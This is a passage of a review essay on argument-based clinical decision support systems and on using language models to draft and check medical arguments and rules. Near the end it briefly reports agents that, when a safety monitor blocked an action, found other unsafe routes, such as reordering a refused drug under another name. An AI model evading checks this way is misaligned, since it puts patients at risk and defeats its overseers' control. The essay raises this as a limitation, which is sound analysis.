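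| CAPSULE | Prescriptions by general practitioners (GPs) | Simulated cases, 42 doctors | Advice alone against advice with reasons |
| LISA | Chemotherapy doses for children with leukaemia | Simulated cases, 36 clinicians | Whole system against paper records |
| Experts' Dialogue Game | Joint diagnosis by several specialists | Prototype and user study | None |
| CONSULT | Blood pressure treatment after a stroke | Worked cases | Results against one GP's judgement |
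| Method for clashing guidelines | Treatment of patients with several diseases | Worked case | None |
| Guardian Agent | Medical plans made by other programs | Scenario | None |

Only the CAPSULE experiment separated the effect of the reasons from the effect of the advice.

### Ranking treatments by arguments for and against

Much of this work goes back to John Fox, who worked at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London and its successor, Cancer Research UK. In his approach, a program collects the reasons for and against each option and ranks the options by the balance. *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning* (Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson, 2013) sets out the logic, first presented in 1993. Each argument consists of a claim, its grounds and a sign. A plus means the argument supports the claim, a minus means it counts against the claim, and a double plus or double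 minus means it is conclusive.

In an invented case, a man with a stomach ulcer needs something for a painful knee.

| | Paracetamol | Ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|
| For | It is cheap; it is easy on the stomach | It reduces swelling; it worked last time; he prefers it |
| Against | It did little for him last year | He has a stomach ulcer |
| Balance | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

Simply counting arguments ranks ibuprofen first, although the drug could make the ulcer bleed. A programmer can prevent this by giving the ulcer argument a double minus, which outweighs any number of ordinary arguments for the drug, but then somebody has to mark every serious danger in advance. ProCLAIM's grounded test is more cautious because one unanswered objection defeats an option, however many advantages it has.

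The signs can also be numbers. Fox and colleagues take two arguments that an elderly patient who has lost weight has cancer, one with strength 0.7 and the other 0.5, and combine them as 0.7 + 0.5 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.85. They chose the numbers arbitrarily, and the formula is valid only if the two arguments are independent. If both rested on the same symptom, the program would count it twice and overstate the case for cancer. Another version, which is closer to ProCLAIM, first removes any argument that an undefeated argument defeats and then adds up the rest.

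A program that uses this logic in a clinic also needs instructions for when to make each decision and what data to collect first. Fox's group developed the programming language PROforma for this purpose. A programmer describes a guideline as a set of tasks, such as asking for a test result, making a decision or giving a drug, and groups them into plans. The computer can then run the guideline step by step. Fox, Black and colleagues explain in *Towards a general model for argumentation services* that PROforma contains the group's logic of argument. Fox calls the language a key practical result of the research.

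*The Syntax and Semantics of the PROforma Guideline Modeling Language* (Sutton and Fox, 2003) reports that developers had already used PROforma to build and deploy a range of clinical systems. In *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (2006), Sutton, Taylor and Earle used it for a system that monitors people with high blood pressure, mostly without visits to their GP. Such projects show that programmers can turn guidelines into working PROforma programs, but not that doctors make better decisions when they can see the arguments.

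### CAPSULE and the reasons that doctors did not open

Walton, Gierl and colleagues, including Fox, came closest to testing this in *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases* (1997). They took 40 problems from real patients' notes at a health centre and asked five experts to agree on a ranking of the best treatments for each. Their program, CAPSULE, used 800 stored facts to reproduce the experts' choices.

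The researchers then took a laptop to 42 GPs in and around Oxford. Each GP prescribed for 36 of the cases, 12 with each of three displays. The first display listed drugs alphabetically. The second showed a short list with the best choice at the top. The third showed the same short list and let the doctor open the program's reasons with one click or keystroke. A typical explanation gave reasons both for and against a drug, such as that it was generic and recommended but relatively expensive.

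| Median result | Alphabetical list | Ranked list | Ranked list with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the doctor ignored a cheaper, equally effective drug | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Prescribing score, out of 8 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

The ranked list clearly helped, but adding the reasons made no significant difference. Seventeen of the 42 doctors never opened them, and only five of the 41 interviewed found them helpful. If doctors don't read the reasons, the American review criterion could become an empty formality.

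Reasons may still be useful despite this result. In the pilot study, doctors ignored a cheaper drug in 31% of cases with the alphabetical list, 20% with the ranked list and 12% when the ranked list came with reasons. The main experiment also had a flaw, in that it assigned cases unevenly. Of the 42 doctors, 28 saw the first set of 12 cases with reasons, but only seven saw that set with the ranked list alone. Walton and colleagues concluded after further analysis that this had not biased the result, but it affected the comparison between the ranked list with and without reasons more than the comparison between the ranked and alphabetical lists.

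A more serious limitation for safety is that CAPSULE's advice was never wrong by the experiment's standard. The program reproduced the experts' choices exactly, and the researchers scored the doctors by their agreement with the same experts, so a doctor who always picked the top drug without thinking would have scored very well. The experiment therefore could not show whether reasons help doctors notice bad advice, which is the main purpose of giving reasons in a safety check.

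The doctors might also have read the reasons more often if they hadn't had to click to see them. Walton and colleagues cite evidence that advice is more convincing when the explanation comes with it. But a display that makes all advice more convincing could do harm when the advice is wrong.

The experiment also showed that CAPSULE could match the experts only if it had data on which drugs patients preferred and how well earlier drugs had worked for them. GPs' computers recorded neither, so somebody would have had to type in this information during a busy consultation.

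### LISA and MATE

Children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia take chemotherapy tablets for a long time, and their doctors adjust the doses every week. *LISA* (Bury, Hurt and colleagues, 2005) describes a web-based system that supports these decisions. The system gives the hospitals that share a child's care a common record of blood results and past doses. It also proposes the next dose and, according to the review *Barriers and facilitators of health professionals in adopting digital health-related tools*, explains its proposal.

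In an experiment, 36 clinicians with different levels of experience chose doses for eight simulated patients, four with LISA and four with paper records. This tested the system as a whole, so any improvement could have come from the clearer record, the automatic calculation, the proposed dose or the explanation. To find out whether the explanation matters, the researchers would have needed a third group of cases with everything except the explanation, as in the CAPSULE experiment.

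*Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* reports a similar crossover study of the first assessment of patients with suspected breast cancer, with 24 British breast clinicians taking part. This study, too, evaluated a complete decision support system rather than its arguments.

MATE is a decision support system for the meetings where cancer specialists agree on each patient's treatment. Patkar, Acosta and colleagues (2012), in *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings*, say that these meetings often have too many competing agendas to achieve their full potential. MATE generates recommendations from a patient's tissue results and other diagnostic data, according to the review *Optimising the quality of multidisciplinary team meetings*. The developers tried it in breast cancer meetings at the Royal Free Hospital in London.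 Patkar, Acosta and colleagues (2011) argue for such support more generally in *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings*.

A field study like this can reveal problems that simulated cases hide, such as missing test results or specialists who are too busy to look at the screen. But Patkar and colleagues measured whether decisions complied with guidelines, which is a weak test of a program built from guidelines. High agreement may mainly show that the programmers copied the rules correctly. A team that departs from the guideline for a good reason scores worse. A team that follows MATE's advice may have been persuaded by the arguments or may simply have accepted the top recommendation.

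### When two guidelines clash

A patient with several diseases may fall under several guidelines, each written as if the patient had only one disease. *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (Čyras and Oliveira, 2019) addresses this with assumption-based argumentation, in which a program assumes that some statements hold unless an argument shows otherwise. The program in this paper assumes that every recommendation applies to the patient, then looks for reasons to drop some of them.

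In the main example, a diabetes guideline recommends that the patient take an NSAID, a type of painkiller that includes aspirin and ibuprofen, to make the blood clot less easily. An osteoarthritis guideline recommends against aspirin because it increases bleeding in the stomach and gut. If the patient already has such bleeding, there is an argument for giving aspirin and an argument against it, and each attacks the other.

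The program then uses the patient's preferences between treatments and the clinician's priorities among the goals of treatment.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| No bleeding | Give an NSAID such as aspirin |
| Bleeding, and another NSAID is available | Give the other drug, such as ibuprofen |
| Bleeding, only aspirin is available, and the patient insists on treatment | Give aspirin |
| Bleeding, only aspirin is available, the patient has no preference, and the clinician puts avoiding bleeding first | Do not give aspirin |

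Unlike ProCLAIM, the program reverses an attack by a less preferred recommendation on a more preferred one instead of cancelling it. Cancelling a one-way attack could leave two contradictory recommendations with no attack between them, and the program might accept both. Reversing the attack ensures that it accepts at most one.

Two of the results in the table would worry a doctor. The second row replaces aspirin with ibuprofen, which can also cause stomach bleeding and is not a standard substitute for aspirin in preventing clots. The program doesn't detect this problem because its data omit it. Čyras and Oliveira chose the example to explain their logic, not as medical advice, but a program with the same gap in its data would make the same mistake. In the third row, a patient's wish overrides a warning about bleeding. Patients have a right to refuse treatment, but they don't usually have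 a right to a drug their doctor considers dangerous. A hospital could avoid this result by entering its most serious warnings as fixed rules, because the program applies preferences only to assumptions.

The guideline format that Čyras and Oliveira use can record the likelihood of each effect and the strength of the evidence for it, but their method uses neither. A rare bleed therefore counts as much as a common one, as in ProCLAIM. They tested the method on a case study from earlier research and call the outcome "arguably desirable". This worked example shows that the method can produce a sensible answer, but does not show how often it would do so for real patients.

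### CONSULT and treatment after a stroke

The CONSULT project in Britain (2017–2020) combined guidelines, preferences and patient data in one design. *Towards an Argumentation System for Supporting Patients in Self-Managing their Chronic Conditions*, by Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues, describes a system to help stroke patients control their blood pressure and so avoid another stroke. The system uses the patient's medical record, readings from wearable sensors, and the British guideline for high blood pressure.

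CONSULT builds an argument for each possible treatment from one scheme: given the facts about the patient and the goal of treatment, this treatment promotes the goal, so the doctor should consider it. It then asks three critical questions:

- Has this treatment already failed for this patient?
- Has it caused the patient side effects?
- Is there an equivalent treatment that costs less?

A "yes" to any of these questions produces an argument against the treatment. In the researchers' example, Eric is 52, overweight and recovering from a stroke. Because he is under 55, the guideline recommends an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two types of blood pressure drug. If an ACE inhibitor had previously given him a dry cough, a "yes" to the second question would defeat the argument for that drug, leaving the ARB.

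Eric, a patient, would rather change his diet and exercise than take a drug, but his GP prefers a drug. The CONSULT system can treat these preferences as arguments that attack each other. Kökciyan and colleagues use the grounded extension, which leaves both arguments undecided if neither preference is ranked above the other. Eric and his GP then have to settle the question themselves, which seems right.

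Cost needs more careful handling, because in CONSULT a cheaper equivalent defeats a treatment in the same way as a past side effect does. This may suit a health service with a limited budget, but a reviewer would want to know whether a treatment was rejected for safety or cost.

The project also had trouble turning a guideline into rules. The guideline text that Kökciyan and colleagues quote covers people "aged under 55" and "aged over 55", but not those who are exactly 55. Their rules put these patients in the older group. The text also recommends a third type of drug for Black patients of any age, but the rule for under-55s makes no exception for them. A Black patient of 40 would therefore match both rules, and CONSULT would build arguments for drugs that were probably not intended as a first choice for that patient. Such faults in the rules affect an argument-based program just as they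 affect an ordinary checker.

In *Argumentation schemes for clinical decision support*, Sassoon, Kökciyan and colleagues (2021) developed a fuller set of schemes. These distinguish, for example, between a drug known to harm a certain group of patients, which is ruled out, and one that has caused a bad reaction in the patient being treated, which may still be allowed. The researchers made the schemes specific to treatment because earlier work on organ donation had suggested that general ones were too abstract for clinicians to use.

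Sassoon and colleagues obtained the schemes by interviewing one GP, then asked the same GP to check the results on a set of cases about high blood pressure. This shows that the schemes capture how that doctor thinks. Another GP might reason differently, and Sassoon and colleagues say they need a larger group of experts to evaluate the schemes fully. They were preparing new cases for a panel of GPs and planned to study whether the schemes made clinicians trust the system more, although greater trust is a benefit only if the advice is sound.

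### Arguments made to explain a diagnosis

In the systems described so far, the arguments produce the recommendation. A program can also reach a conclusion another way and construct an argument for it afterwards. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, studied explanations of this second kind with eight doctors specialising in neurology or epilepsy from two German hospitals.

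The doctors assessed explanations for ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. Four had epileptic seizures, three fainted, and three had seizures with a psychological cause. A statistical model of risk factors, diseases and symptoms predicted each diagnosis, and the researchers turned its output into three types of argument. The examples here are invented.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
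| Main features | Because she bit her tongue and was confused afterwards, she most likely had an epileptic seizure |
| Counterfactual | If she had been standing in a hot room and recovered within seconds, she would most likely have fainted |
| Exclusion | Because she was lying down and her muscles stiffened first, fainting can most likely be ruled out |

The doctors completed a survey about these explanations and then gave interviews. The researchers also asked whether the doctors would use such an explanation to justify a decision to a colleague, which is a more demanding test than asking whether they liked it. A study of eight doctors and ten patients can reveal problems and suggest improvements, but it cannot show which type of explanation leads to fewer wrong diagnoses. The ten patients were among 32 whose data helped build the model, so its predictions may have looked more reliable than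 they would for new patients.

To build the first type of argument, Liedeker and colleagues used a standard technique to pick out the two features that had most influenced the model. If medical experts had not listed one of these as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential feature from the experts' list. The explanation then sounds more medical but is less faithful to the model, which is a problem for anyone auditing the decision. If the model had relied on something irrelevant, such as a quirk of how one hospital writes its letters, the replacement would hide the fault from the doctor.

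Liedeker and colleagues also describe earlier research in which clinicians compared explanations of unexpected responses to treatment. The clinicians preferred text to diagrams and, in some situations, fewer explanations. Together with the reasons left unopened in CAPSULE, this suggests that it may be better to store the complete set of arguments but show the doctor only the decisive one.

*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) describes a web prototype in which medical specialists question each other, rather than a program, under set rules. A participant who questions a claim must say whether they don't understand why it is true, don't accept it, or don't know what a term means. In one invented discussion, a psychologist suggests depression, a hormone specialist suggests an underactive thyroid, and each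 has to justify the diagnosis before they agree on blood tests. The researchers report that a user study confirmed that the tool meets specialists' needs for collaboration. They evaluated the design of the discussion, not the accuracy of the diagnoses.

### An agent that disputes other agents' plans

Of these systems, the Guardian Agent is the closest to a checker. Modgil and Fox's *A Guardian Agent Approach to Safety in Medical Multi-agent Systems* describes a hypothetical hospital in which several programs, or agents, plan different parts of a patient's care. One agent, the Guardian, assesses whether these plans are safe and exchanges arguments about them with the other agents.

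For example, an agent that plans heart treatment might propose aspirin for a patient with a stomach ulcer. The Guardian would object that the patient could bleed. The heart agent could then add a drug that protects the stomach, withdraw the aspirin or propose something else, and the Guardian would examine the new plan. A safety bag, by contrast, would only block the aspirin, and the heart agent would have to find an alternative without being given the reason.

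This exchange could save time and preserve useful treatment, but it also gives the planning agent a chance to persuade the Guardian to approve an unsafe plan. The Guardian therefore needs authority to stop a plan while an objection is unresolved. It also needs its own access to the patient's data, in case the planning agent's record doesn't mention the ulcer.

Modgil and Fox used the scenario to guide theoretical work and identify what the software would need. They do not report a trial, so the Guardian Agent is a worked example of how such a checker might behave.

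*Using Arguing Agents to increase the Human Organ Pool for Transplantation*, by Tolchinsky, Cortés and colleagues, proposes using argument to reduce the number of donor organs discarded. It reports that Catalonia, a world leader in transplantation, was discarding about 20% of kidneys, 60% of hearts and 85% of lungs from known donors. The proposed system, an early form of ProCLAIM's debate, would let every transplant unit with a suitable patient contest the donor hospital's decision about an organ.

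Hospitals already count discarded organs, so a trial could measure whether the system reduced that number. It could also follow the recipients to see whether the additional transplants succeeded. Tolchinsky and colleagues present a design and do not report such a trial. They accept that a drastic improvement may not be realistic, but point out that even a small one would save lives.

### Wastewater and air traffic

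Researchers have also applied ProCLAIM to industrial wastewater. In a hypothetical case, a factory needs to empty a tank of acidic waste into the sewer. The operator of the treatment works downstream objects that the acid would kill the bacteria that clean the water. The factory offers to neutralise the acid first. The operator replies that the neutralised waste would still contain too much salt, and the factory proposes to release it slowly over two days. ProCLAIM might suit this kind of dispute because these moves match its critical questions about whether an effect will happen and whether a further action could prevent it.

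But this case differs from a transplant in two important ways. The factory's permit may set a legal limit on what it can discharge, which no argument can override. Conditions can also change during the two days, for example if heavy rain fills the sewer, so a verdict that was right at first may become wrong. A checker for wastewater would have to treat legal limits as fixed and repeat its calculation whenever the measurements changed.

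For air traffic control, researchers have combined argumentation with model checking, in which software searches every state that a model of a system can reach for unsafe ones. For example, one rule might keep a departing aircraft below 5,000 feet because of traffic above, while another requires it to climb over high ground. Arguments could establish which rule should take priority. The model checker could then search for any sequence of events in which the climb brings the aircraft too close to the traffic, and each sequence it found would become a new argument against the climb.

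This would address one of ProCLAIM's main weaknesses, because the software could find objections that no person had thought to raise. But it would find only dangers that the model represents, and a realistic model of busy airspace can have too many states to explore. The method is therefore better suited to testing procedures before controllers use them than to checking instructions seconds before a pilot acts on them.

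Fox's logic has also been used in toxicology. Liedeker and colleagues describe StAR, a system that gives arguments for and against the claim that a chemical causes cancer and can offer useful advice when there are no statistics. But it assesses chemicals, not the decisions of people or programs that run a plant. No argument-based check on operating decisions in aviation or process plants appears to have gone beyond a prototype.

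## Using language models to write and challenge the arguments

People had to write the rules and arguments by hand for most of the systems described so far. A language model can read a guideline and a patient's notes and draft the arguments in seconds. But it may judge the same arguments differently from one day to the next, so researchers often leave the verdict to a solver, an ordinary program that calculates which arguments hold up against the objections to them.

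*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) argues for dividing the work between a language model and a solver. The model proposes arguments and attacks in a fixed format, with a pointer from each argument to the text it came from. The solver then computes the verdict, which is always the same for the same arguments and attacks. If a doctor adds a contraindication, the solver recalculates everything that depends on it.

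### One proposal and four possible errors

Suppose a doctor proposes TMP/Sulfa to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia in a patient with weak immunity. The patient takes warfarin, and a scanned letter from 2019 mentions a severe reaction to co-trimoxazole, the British name for TMP/Sulfa. The model should write four arguments from the patient's record and the hospital's guideline.

| Name | Argument | Attacks |
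|---|---|---|
| Treat | TMP/Sulfa will prevent pneumonia, so give it | Nothing |
| Bleeding | The patient takes warfarin and is likely to bleed | Treat, Monitoring |
| Monitoring | Frequent blood tests and less warfarin will prevent bleeding | Bleeding |
| Reaction | The patient reacted severely to this drug in 2019 | Treat |

The guideline ranks Monitoring above Bleeding for patients who can attend frequent blood tests. This patient can, so Monitoring prevails over Bleeding. But no argument attacks Reaction, so Reaction belongs to the grounded extension. Reaction defeats Treat, so the checker should stop the order. The language model could make this result wrong in several ways.

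| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fact | The model does not read the scanned letter | Nobody submits Reaction, and the order passes |
| Invented rule | The model writes that reactions over five years old do not count, which is not in the guideline | The invented rule defeats Reaction, and the order passes |
| Missing attack | The model does not recognise co-trimoxazole as TMP/Sulfa | Reaction attacks nothing, and the order passes |
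| Wrong preference | A second patient has no allergy but cannot attend blood tests, and the model still ranks Monitoring first | The order passes although Bleeding should defeat it |

The solver calculates correctly every time, so an investigator who reran it would get the same wrong verdict. With pointers to the source text, the investigator could catch the invented rule, because its pointer would lead to nothing that supports it, but not the missed letter, because there is no argument to attach a pointer to.

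### ArgMed-Agents

*ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early pipeline of this kind. A language model called the generator proposes a treatment. A second, the verifier, raises critical questions about the proposal, such as whether the treatment has caused side effects. If an answer counts against the proposal, the generator writes a new argument that attacks the proposal. When the verifier raises no more objections, or the exchange reaches its limit, a solver looks for a consistent set of arguments.

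In one example, an 18-year-old woman with a tremor needs a drug to prevent headaches. The system proposed valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil, then rejected valproic acid because of two arguments about its side effects. The arguments for the other two drugs attack each other because she should take only one, and the system offered either. The grounded test would have left both undecided. Propranolol is also a standard treatment for her kind of tremor, which is a good reason to prefer it, but the solver treated the two drugs as equally good.

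Hong and colleagues tested the system on 300 questions from MedQA, which contains American medical licensing questions, and 300 from PubMedQA, which contains research questions about the abstracts of medical papers.

| Model and method | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 52.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 48.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with ArgMed-Agents | 62.1% | 78.3% |
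| GPT-4, direct answer | 67.8% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 with ArgMed-Agents | 83.3% | 81.6% |

The gain on MedQA is large, but on PubMedQA, GPT-4 with ArgMed-Agents beat step-by-step reasoning by only about 13 questions, which could be chance. The cause of the gains is also unclear, because ArgMed-Agents called the model many times per question and Hong and colleagues did not test a version that made the same calls without the solver. Exam questions are also easier to work from than a hospital file, because they give the model the relevant facts.

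The researchers tested the explanations without doctors, by training another language model to predict each decision from the record of the reasoning. That model was right 91% of the time with records from ArgMed-Agents and 73% with records from step-by-step reasoning, where both methods used GPT-4. But the ArgMed-Agents record included the arguments and attacks, from which a reader can work out much of the answer.

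Hong and colleagues also conjectured that the system has made a reasoning error exactly when no treatment survives. In their data, they could identify an error in 63% of such cases. It is therefore useful to call a doctor when no treatment survives, but a surviving treatment does not prove that the reasoning was sound.

### Whether the solver improves accuracy

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced a method that several later systems build on. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. A solver then combines the strengths on each side with the formula from Fox and colleagues' cancer example, which for strengths v₁ to vₙ gives

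1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

Let s be the combined support, a be the combined attack and b be the claim's starting score. If s is larger than a, the final score is b + (1 − b)(s − a). If a is larger, the final score is b − b(a − s).

As with simple counting, minor advantages can outweigh a serious danger. Suppose the model gives Reaction a strength of 0.8 and three mild advantages of TMP/Sulfa 0.5 each: it is cheap, it comes as a tablet and the ward's staff know it well. The combined support is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so Treat rises from 0.5 to about 0.54 and passes. The original method avoids this particular case by allowing at most one supporter per argument, but later versions allow any number.

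*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) comes closest to separating the solver's contribution from the model's. The study used 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates, such as whether one side won or whether the US Supreme Court ruled for the petitioner. It used both an ordinary language model and a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of text.

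| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues' method, with two levels of arguments | 64.6% |
| Language model answers directly | 74.4% |
| Language model judges the new method's arguments | 75.1% |
| Decision model answers directly | 77.0% |
| Solver evaluates the new method's arguments | 78.4% |

The third and fifth methods used the same arguments, attacks and scores, so the solver added about 3 percentage points of accuracy. But the new method uses the decision model's answer as its starting score, and the arguments improved on that answer alone by only 1.4 points, or about 31 questions. With a neutral starting score, accuracy fell to 74.8%, hardly better than asking the language model directly. On questions where the decision model's confidence was at least 80%, the arguments corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33.

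Han and colleagues also used the grounded test to sort conflicting evidence in three sets of fact-checking questions. With ten pieces of evidence per question, the test accepted all ten in 73%, 82% and 94% of cases, so it usually gave the model no information. It seemed more useful when it rejected something. On one set, the method beat a decision model with the same evidence by 8.5 points in those cases, compared with 2.5 points when the test accepted everything. In these experiments, a language model gave the final answer and the solver's output was only advisory.

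None of these questions is about a patient or an industrial plant. Repeatable verdicts are a stronger reason to add a solver to a safety check than a gain of a few points in accuracy.

### Writing the arguments once

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, which writes arguments from guidelines once and reuses them for every patient. People can therefore approve the arguments in advance, which they can't do when a pipeline writes new ones for every case.

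They applied it to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model wrote arguments for and against nine treatments, based on four guidelines. It also wrote the conditions under which each argument applies, using a restricted format. One objection, for example, applies only if the tumour involves a brain area with a critical function or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of daily functioning. For a new patient, the model only extracts values such as this score. Ordinary code then selects the arguments that apply and calculates the result.

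Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients, using rules an oncologist had reviewed to determine the correct answers. The best version matched 88.2% of these answers, compared with 86.3% when the same language model answered directly, and the model wrote only about a quarter as much text. But scores across the 16 versions ranged from 44% to 88%, and a hospital would not know beforehand which version to choose.

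The scoring was also lenient. A score of 0.5 or higher matched "recommended", 0.5 or lower matched "not recommended", and anything from 0.25 to 0.75 matched "maybe". As described, a program that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every answer. In the better versions of ArgEval, a treatment starts at 0.5 and stays there if no argument applies. A separate measure of how well each method ranked the treatments is more reassuring. The best version scored 0.977 and the model alone scored 0.953.

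If an oncologist corrects an argument for one patient, ArgEval uses the correction for every later patient to whom the argument applies. This saves work, but it also repeats any bad correction for all of those patients. A hospital should therefore review each correction as it would a change to a protocol.

### When the rules are mistranslated

A solver can prove that a decision follows from the rules, but the proof is worthless if the rules misstate the guideline. Suppose a guideline contains 40 rules, and a model translates each one correctly with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that the whole set is correct is

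0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

At least one of the 40 rules is therefore probably wrong. For a 95% chance that all of them are right, the model would have to translate each rule correctly 99.87% of the time.

A faulty rule matters only to the patients it covers. If five of the rules apply to a patient, the chance that all five are right is about 90%. Errors may also be correlated, since a model that misreads a phrase once may misread it everywhere. A perfect set is then more likely than calculated, but a faulty set will tend to have several faults.

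Measured error rates are far higher than 2%. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn British guidelines into executable rules, 40 for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians compared the rules with the original text and, on average, judged only about 55% of the lung cancer rules completely correct. The pancreatic rules were better, perhaps because all the worked examples in the model's instructions came from the pancreatic cancer guideline.

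The model rarely invented anything. More often it dropped a detail, such as the word "urgent". One recommendation tells doctors to offer a CT scan before draining the bile duct, but the model consistently failed to represent the draining as a separate step, so it lost the order of the two steps.

The researchers then applied the pancreatic rules to 20 patient descriptions. The system produced 77% of the recommendations it should have, and 89% of those it produced were right. Gupta and colleagues blame most of the errors on facts that the model missed or added when it read the descriptions, so correct rules alone would not have prevented them. The errors also clustered, with the system missing the same recommendation for at least seven patients.

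Missing facts are especially risky here because the rule language treats anything unstated as false. A rule for patients without jaundice would apply to a patient whose notes don't mention it. Gupta and colleagues want clinicians to make sure the system distinguishes absent conditions from unknown ones.

Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, report a larger check. Their system translated 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a family of diabetes drugs that doctors also use for heart and kidney disease. One of the researchers, an expert in medicine and data science, examined 565 rules and found 80.1% correct. The main faults were:

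| Fault | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | 63 | A rule from a section on diabetes omits that the patient must have diabetes |
| Wrong drug | 23 | The model confuses two drugs from the same family |
| Distorted condition | 14 | "Above" becomes "below" |
| Wrong strength or direction | 9 | "Should be considered" becomes "recommended" |

With independent errors at this rate, a set of 40 rules would have about one chance in 7,000 of being entirely correct.

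The solver was nevertheless very useful for finding rules that conflict. The 565 rules form 159,330 pairs, far too many for a person to compare. In a test on 226 pairs, the system found 90% of the conflicts and GPT-5 found 19%, even though nobody had corrected the system's translations. Xie and Du drew the test pairs from their own system's output and had experts correct them. This favours their system, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

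The same problem affects agents outside medicine. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language preserved the original meaning. They warn that translations often have valid syntax but the wrong meaning, which gives false assurance. They rate the certainty of most of the field's evidence as very low, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

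### Approving rules and checking arguments

A person should approve every rule, though reviewers will miss some errors. Gupta and colleagues made approval easier by showing clinicians the original sentence, the formal rule and a plain-English version of the rule. If a model gets 20% of rules wrong and reviewers catch nine errors in ten, 2% of the rules will still be wrong, and a set of 40 will have a 45% chance of being entirely correct. If the model gets only 2% wrong, the same review raises that chance to 92%. A hospital should also test the approved rules on both safe and dangerous cases, as it would with ordinary alerts.

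Starting from something more precise than prose would help. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes MedDEx, a system that takes some of its rules directly from published decision trees. Two AI coding assistants wrote the code and the researchers checked it, but the researchers say their check was not independent clinical validation. A language model judges whether a clinical condition holds, so the system could give a wrong answer about a patient even if the tree is correct.

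Restricted templates let a simple program reject some errors, such as a word where a rule needs a number. Many developers instead ask a second language model to review the first one's arguments. Bąba and Chudziak (2026) compared the two kinds of check in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*. They took human-made maps of the arguments and links in 112 short texts and inserted faults such as duplicate names, links to nothing and arguments that support each other in a circle.

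| | Simple program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted faults found in at least one of three runs | 100% | 96–100%, depending on the fault |
| Correct maps it objected to | 0 of 112 | 11 of 112 |
| Changed its verdict when given the same correct map again | Never | 6.2% of maps |
| Typical time | About 1 millisecond | 2.8 seconds |

The language model was good at finding the faults but unreliable on correct maps. It objected more often to maps with exceptions, sometimes because it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. In a hospital, that mistake could lead it to treat a contraindication as a reason to give the drug.

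Bąba and Chudziak recommend using the simple program first, then a solver, then a language model for questions of meaning, and a person for whatever remains. They have not yet tested the whole sequence. The solver would flag any map whose main claim fails, which makes sense for a text written to defend that claim. A safety checker must treat such a result differently, because defeating a proposal may be the right outcome.

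Checking the arguments' structure would not find the missed letter about co-trimoxazole, because the arguments are well formed without it. As with the donor's infection tests, the hospital could start every discussion with the argument "Nobody has confirmed that the patient tolerates this drug". The model could search for the answer, and the order would not pass if it didn't look.

### Records before actions

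An agent that can act on its own conclusions also needs a control between the verdict and the action. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes that an agent must write a standard record before it can store a memory, approve a plan or update an obligation. The record includes the claim, the kind of reasoning it needs, the evidence, the tests, anything missing and the verdict. Under this rule, the agent would have to write such a record before the order for TMP/Sulfa could reach the pharmacy.

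In the paper's main illustration, an agent plans a rescue during a flood. Its model of the situation predicts success, but other scores show that the prediction has little support. The agent postpones the plan, asks a drone for another observation and adds a correction without erasing the first record.

Chang and Chang invented this scenario and claim no test results. They describe TRACE as a better way to explain why a system let something through, rather than a better gate. TRACE's weakness is that the agent's own software fills in the record. If the model overlooked the letter from 2019, it might not list the patient's drug reactions as missing.

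Checking each action may also fail to make the whole task safe. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Similarly, a hospital agent whose order for TMP/Sulfa is refused might try ordering the same drug under the name co-trimoxazole.

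### Lower cost, less transparency

Language models could remove the main obstacle to argument-based checkers, which is the work of writing everything by hand. An expert who reviews 40 draft rules probably works faster than one who writes them from scratch, and can repeat the review when the guideline changes. But Gupta and colleagues have not yet measured the time saved, and Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting the arguments could take longer than working without them.

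One objection to using language models is that they bring back the opacity that formal argumentation was supposed to remove. Dejl and colleagues call their arguments a faithful explanation because the verdict is calculated from them. The arguments do explain the calculation, but not why the model gave one argument a strength of 0.8 instead of 0.4, or why it left another out. Prompting the model to explain these choices would not settle the matter, because the explanation it generates may not describe what actually produced them.

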